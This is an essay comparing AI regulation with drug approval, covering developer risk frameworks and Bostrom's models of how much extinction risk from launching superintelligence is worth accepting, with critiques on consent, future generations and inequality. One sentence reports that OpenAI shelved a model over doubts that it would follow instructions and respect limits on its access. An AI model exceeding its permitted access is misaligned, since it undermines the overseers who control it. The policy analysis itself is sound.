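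A fixed standard works only if someone can meet it. Aircraft makers can, because they know how to build a safe airliner. But if no AI developer can yet show that a very capable model is safe, a strict standard blocks all such models, even one that might do a lot of good. The FDA faced this problem with early AIDS drugs and relaxed its requirements. An AI regulator could keep the standard for public release and let vetted researchers use such models under tighter control, as Anthropic does with its tiers of access to Mythos.

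Amodei would be far more lenient with medicines that AI helps invent. He worries that the FDA and its European counterpart, whose process typically takes seven to eight years for a drug candidate, will delay treatments that work. He wants them to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments and to consider more flexible forms of accelerated approval. This is consistent with his strictness about AI models, because a model that can design a weapon poses far more risk to third parties than a new cancer drug does.

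### Benefits in the developers' own rules

Because the United States does not require legal approval before release, developers mostly apply their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. If a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before releasing it. The threshold depended on what the model could do, and it did not rise if the model might also help cure a disease.

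Marginal risk changes the starting point for measuring harm and does not count benefits, although it often favors release. It can also let total risk rise gradually. If existing models pose 10 units of risk and each new model may add up to 1, ten releases could bring the total to 20 without any developer breaking the rule. OpenAI's framework partly avoided this by measuring a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so new models did not reset the baseline. The same framework let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, but OpenAI first had to say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

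xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to the drug rule. In a draft risk framework from February 2025 it allowed that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular test. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more. The benefit there is fewer attacks, so xAI was setting harm prevented against harm caused, and much of both would fall on the same public. That is easier to justify than asking strangers to bear a risk so that someone else can have a cure.

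The draft's wording was broad enough to cover the cure as well. xAI would have weighed the benefits against the risks itself, and a developer selling a product will rarely underestimate its benefits. xAI's clause would have given a developer the FDA's flexibility without requiring it to convince anyone else of the benefits.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter set risk tiers in advance, based at least partly on capability, and allow a margin for error. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge that its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public, are acceptable. The Code requires developers to write and justify their own criteria, and gives no formula for weighing a medical benefit against the chance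 of a catastrophe.

### Lives lost while a model waits

The main argument against any approval requirement is that regulators may wrongly reject or delay useful models. Patients may die while a useful model awaits review, and newspapers will not blame the regulator for their deaths. In a debate hosted by Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark defended an FDA for AI, and the policy analyst Dean Ball replied that it would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities for the future".

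A rough calculation shows when the argument succeeds. Suppose a new model would save L lives a year beyond what existing models can do, and a review delays it by t years. Let p be the chance that the review catches a flaw that would otherwise kill D people. The review saves more lives than it costs when:

p × D > L × t

Suppose L is 12,000 lives a year and D is 1 million lives, both invented values. A 30-day review would then lead to about 1,000 deaths, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the disaster is more than 1 in 1,000. The 90-day review in the May draft would need a chance of about 1 in 340. A review lasting seven and a half years, the time drugs typically take, would lead to 90,000 deaths and need a 9% chance.

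The argument from unseen lives is therefore a strong objection to copying FDA's timetable but a weak one to a month of testing, which is about 1% of the time a new drug spends in the regulatory process. Shortening that process by a year would do more for patients waiting for AI-designed medicines than skipping a review of the model.

The result depends on measuring L as the gain over existing models. If last year's model can do 90% of the same work, L falls to 1,200 and the threshold for justifying a review is 10 times lower. Developers who count only a release's marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefit. D should likewise exclude damage that criminals can already do with another model, since a review would do little to prevent it.

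Nobody knows p, and it could be close to zero for a badly designed review. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about testing therefore weaken the case for requiring approval before release, since delay causes just as many deaths when a test misses the real danger as when it finds it. Hassabis's plan addresses this by making tests compulsory only after they have been shown to work, but models released before then would face no binding check.

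Ball also replied that the leading companies wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to threaten the government. Companies have sometimes held models back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and in October 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model because of doubts about whether it would follow instructions and respect limits on its access. But Ball was talking about a danger so extreme that it would ruin the company too. A company has much less to lose from a breach like the one in Australia, which harmed another country's government.

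## Superintelligence compared to risky surgery

Drug regulators tolerate more risk when patients will soon die without treatment. In a sense everyone is in that position, since aging and disease will eventually kill almost everyone now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares ordinary mortality to a disease and superintelligence (roughly, AI that far outperforms people) to risky surgery.

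The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery on a heart patient, who may die during the operation but will probably die within months without it. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Bostrom argues that avoiding superintelligence isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a successful launch could bring cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health.

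Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

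Let x be the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, the limit is 1 − 40/120, or about 67%.

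Bostrom has since stressed that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. It is only the level above which a launch no longer raises expected lifespan. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but it would still be a terrible gamble. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Some of his later calculations therefore give each extra year of life slightly less value than the one before.

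### How long to wait

A patient might postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Safety research could likewise reduce the risk from superintelligence, but people die in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula amounts to waiting until the risk falls to:

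(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch point comes when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Around that point, another year of research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the deaths from waiting roughly cancel the gain in safety.

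The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Fast safety research is finished soon, while very slow research gives people little reason to wait. At a 50% risk, the advice is therefore to launch immediately if safety research is going badly. This can look perverse, but it follows from counting only the lifespans of people who are going to die anyway.

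The advice changes a lot if people care less about the distant future. With a 3% discount rate, each year of life counts 3% less than the year before, so years several centuries away hardly count. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. But if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can be a reason to launch sooner.

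Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once the system is ready, that rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year before slowing again. The best plan is to pause for about nine months before release. If developers could build the system immediately, building it and then pausing for 1.3 years would be even better. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He chose the rates for illustration, and part of the case for hurrying disappears if having the finished system doesn't make safety research faster.

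With testing, the launch date depends on results instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom imagines that nobody knows whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify launching earlier. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

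Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or less careful countries, or become permanent. He is more favorable to a pause by a leading developer, which would end when rivals caught up. He writes that letting developers launch only after they meet safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that the criteria would be hard to specify precisely.

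### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He uses invented numbers, supposing that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop taking the risk when a year is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

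How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If utility is more curved, with the curvature parameter γ equal to 2, well-being has an upper limit. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption and they should never start.

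Jones then considers a single risk at launch and allows AI to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
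| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk, while a longer life and fast growth together would justify 29%, because the limit on what consumption can add does not apply to extra years of life. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk even if nobody got any richer.

If the benefit of extra wealth diminishes as quickly as economists often assume, the argument for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on advances in medicine. A developer who promises only prosperity could justify a risk of a few percent at most.

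### One operation for everybody

Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone 20 more years. Someone with 5 years left would then have 25, so under Bostrom's rule that person should accept a risk of up to 1 − 5/25, or 80%. Someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

FDA could approve a drug for the older person and not for the younger one, as it kept ketoconazole tablets approved for deadly infections but withdrew approval for toenail infections. A launch of superintelligence, however, exposes both people to the same risk. At a risk of 40%, the older person's life expectancy rises from 5 years to 15, and the younger person's falls from 60 years to 48.

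The disagreement depends on the size of the benefit and on how people value distant years:

| Result of a successful launch | Limit with 5 years left | With 40 years left | With 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more years | 80% | 33% | 25% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 99.6% | 97% | 96% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 87% | 44% | 34% |

If superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years of life, and they value distant years as much as near ones, the young have almost as much to gain as the old and the conflict between them nearly disappears. It returns if medicine adds only a few decades, or if people discount the distant future.

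A delay in delivering treatment also lowers the limit, especially for the old. Suppose the treatment that adds 20 years takes ten years to reach patients after a launch. With a constant yearly risk of death, the limit for someone who expects 5 more years falls from 80% to about 35%, because that person will probably die before treatment arrives. The limit for someone who expects 60 more years falls only from 25% to 22%. The case for hurrying is strongest for people with few years left, but their case also depends most on cures arriving quickly.

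### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose, and some would not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. Many economists and philosophers think policy should give extra weight to helping the worse off, which would favor an earlier date.

For a population split equally between people with 5 and 60 years left, adding up everyone's expected years gives a risk limit of 38% for the 20-year benefit. If the older group's years count double, the limit rises to 46%. The younger group's own limit is still 25%, so this weighting resolves the disagreement by overriding that group's limit.

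The old may not be worse off than the young, since they have already had many years that the young may never get. Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, which suggests comparing total lifespans.

Another view holds that a life is full at about 70 and that further years add little. Bostrom concedes that this would justify a significantly longer wait, because a failed launch could deprive the young of a full life, which the old have already had. He replies that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one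 month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The study shows that old people value their lives, but it also weakens the claim that the sick have little to lose. Patients who won't give up two months of a year for excellent health may not want to risk the whole year for it.

Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Jones likewise expects the poor to accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Both arguments hold only if the benefits reach the poor, and Bostrom does not address how countries would share them. If someone with 40 years left faces the full risk of the launch but has only a 1-in-4 chance of getting the treatment that adds 20 years, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 33% to 11%.

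### Surgery without consent

A heart patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom has replied that someone can analyze the odds without deciding who should make the choice, just as a patient can study the odds before deciding. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't justify the comparison with surgery, because surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen that person's life.

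A majority vote is an imperfect substitute for individual consent because, as with pig organs, public approval is not consent from each person exposed. Children, who have the most years to lose, normally can't vote. People dying of disease have not agreed to a delay either. That is a good reason to give them a say, but not to let a developer or one government decide for them, which Häggström's demand would at least prevent.

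### People who are not yet born

Leaving out future generations greatly changes how much risk is acceptable. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared the risk of launching AGI with the risk that humanity dies out from other causes while it waits. He found that launching at a risk of a few percent could still be rational for humanity, but that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

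Suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would end it. Launching today carries a 20% risk, and research cuts this by a tenth each year. Waiting about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%, gives humanity the best chance of survival. Bostrom's formula for existing people gives a wait of eight months and a launch risk of 19%. At his average death rate, about half of the people now alive would die during the 29-year wait.

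Häggström accuses Bostrom of using the limited scope as a "deniability clause" that lets him publish an argument for a reckless conclusion and then disown it. Bostrom has replied that he doesn't consider counting only present people the correct moral view by itself, only part of a more plausible one. He adds that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. Both points justify studying the question, but someone who gives future people even modest weight can't take the waiting times as advice.

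Jones found that caring more about the future can also raise the acceptable risk. In one version of his model, γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate. Giving future years more weight then raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations also live longer. But his model compares using AI now with never using it. If people could get the same medicine after a delay, later generations would lose little by waiting. Jones recognizes that delay may be best while safety is still improving. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), and after correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

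### A benefit that nobody has tested

Surgeons know roughly how long patients live after bypass surgery because they have followed many of them. The 1,400-year life expectancy comes from applying young adults' death rate to everyone, and no trial has shown that any treatment can keep everyone's death rate that low. Present AI has done well at diagnosing simulated patients, but that is very far from reversing aging.

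Bostrom considers his figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. His more modest case, with a gain of 20 years, still yields a 33% limit. But this case also assumes that a launch is certain to deliver the benefit if it doesn't kill everyone.

Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a safe superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that otherwise it stays at 40. Life expectancy after a safe launch would then average 53.6 years, and the rule would still permit a 25% risk of killing everyone. Even a small chance of a very large benefit can therefore justify a large risk. Discounting reduces this effect. At a 3% discount rate, even a 10% chance of success would justify only a 7% risk.

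This objection is one of the strongest from a drug regulation standpoint. Even accelerated approval requires evidence that the predicted benefit is reasonably likely, and regulators can withdraw a drug that fails. Supporters can correctly reply that nobody can run a trial of superintelligence without building it, but researchers can at least test whether treatments designed by weaker AI systems slow aging before anyone risks every life on a much larger effect.

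### Safer routes to the same cures

Whether a need is unmet depends on the alternatives. Drug companies and researchers may find treatments for aging with ordinary science or with specialized AI that is much less dangerous than superintelligence. Mythos 5 has already sped up parts of drug design.

Superintelligence should get credit only for the years it adds beyond what these routes would provide. If they would add 15 of the 20 years that a launch promises, the choice would be between 55 years and 60, and the acceptable risk for the average person would fall from 33% to about 8%.

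Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging therapies would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now and carries a 50% risk. If the yearly death rate fell immediately to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. Even a credible prospect of such therapies would be a reason to wait, because people could expect to live long enough to benefit from a safer launch.

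However, he treats this as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He has said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, which is a reasonable answer for someone with 5 years left. It is less persuasive for a 20-year-old, who could benefit from treatments that arrive decades from now.

### What people value beyond their own lifespan

Many people care what happens after they die. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers.

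That argument works for the timing of benefits but misses a difference between ordinary death and extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that having children partly hedges against a person's own death, but not against the end of humanity. Suppose the woman has 5 years left, a launch would give her 20 more, and she values humanity's survival after her death as much as 75 extra years of her own life. Her limit falls from 80% to 20/(5 + 20 + 75), or 20%.

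Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think these are different. Bostrom's rule treats them the same way. At a limit of 33%, it would permit an operation certain to kill almost a third of humanity at random, provided everyone else gained 20 years. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Those differences are real, but extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild or have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's future has a reason to consider the gamble worse than the lottery.

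Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He is guessing, and Bostrom's figures don't measure what people want either. Researchers could survey people of different ages and countries to find out what risk they would accept, as they did with heart failure patients.
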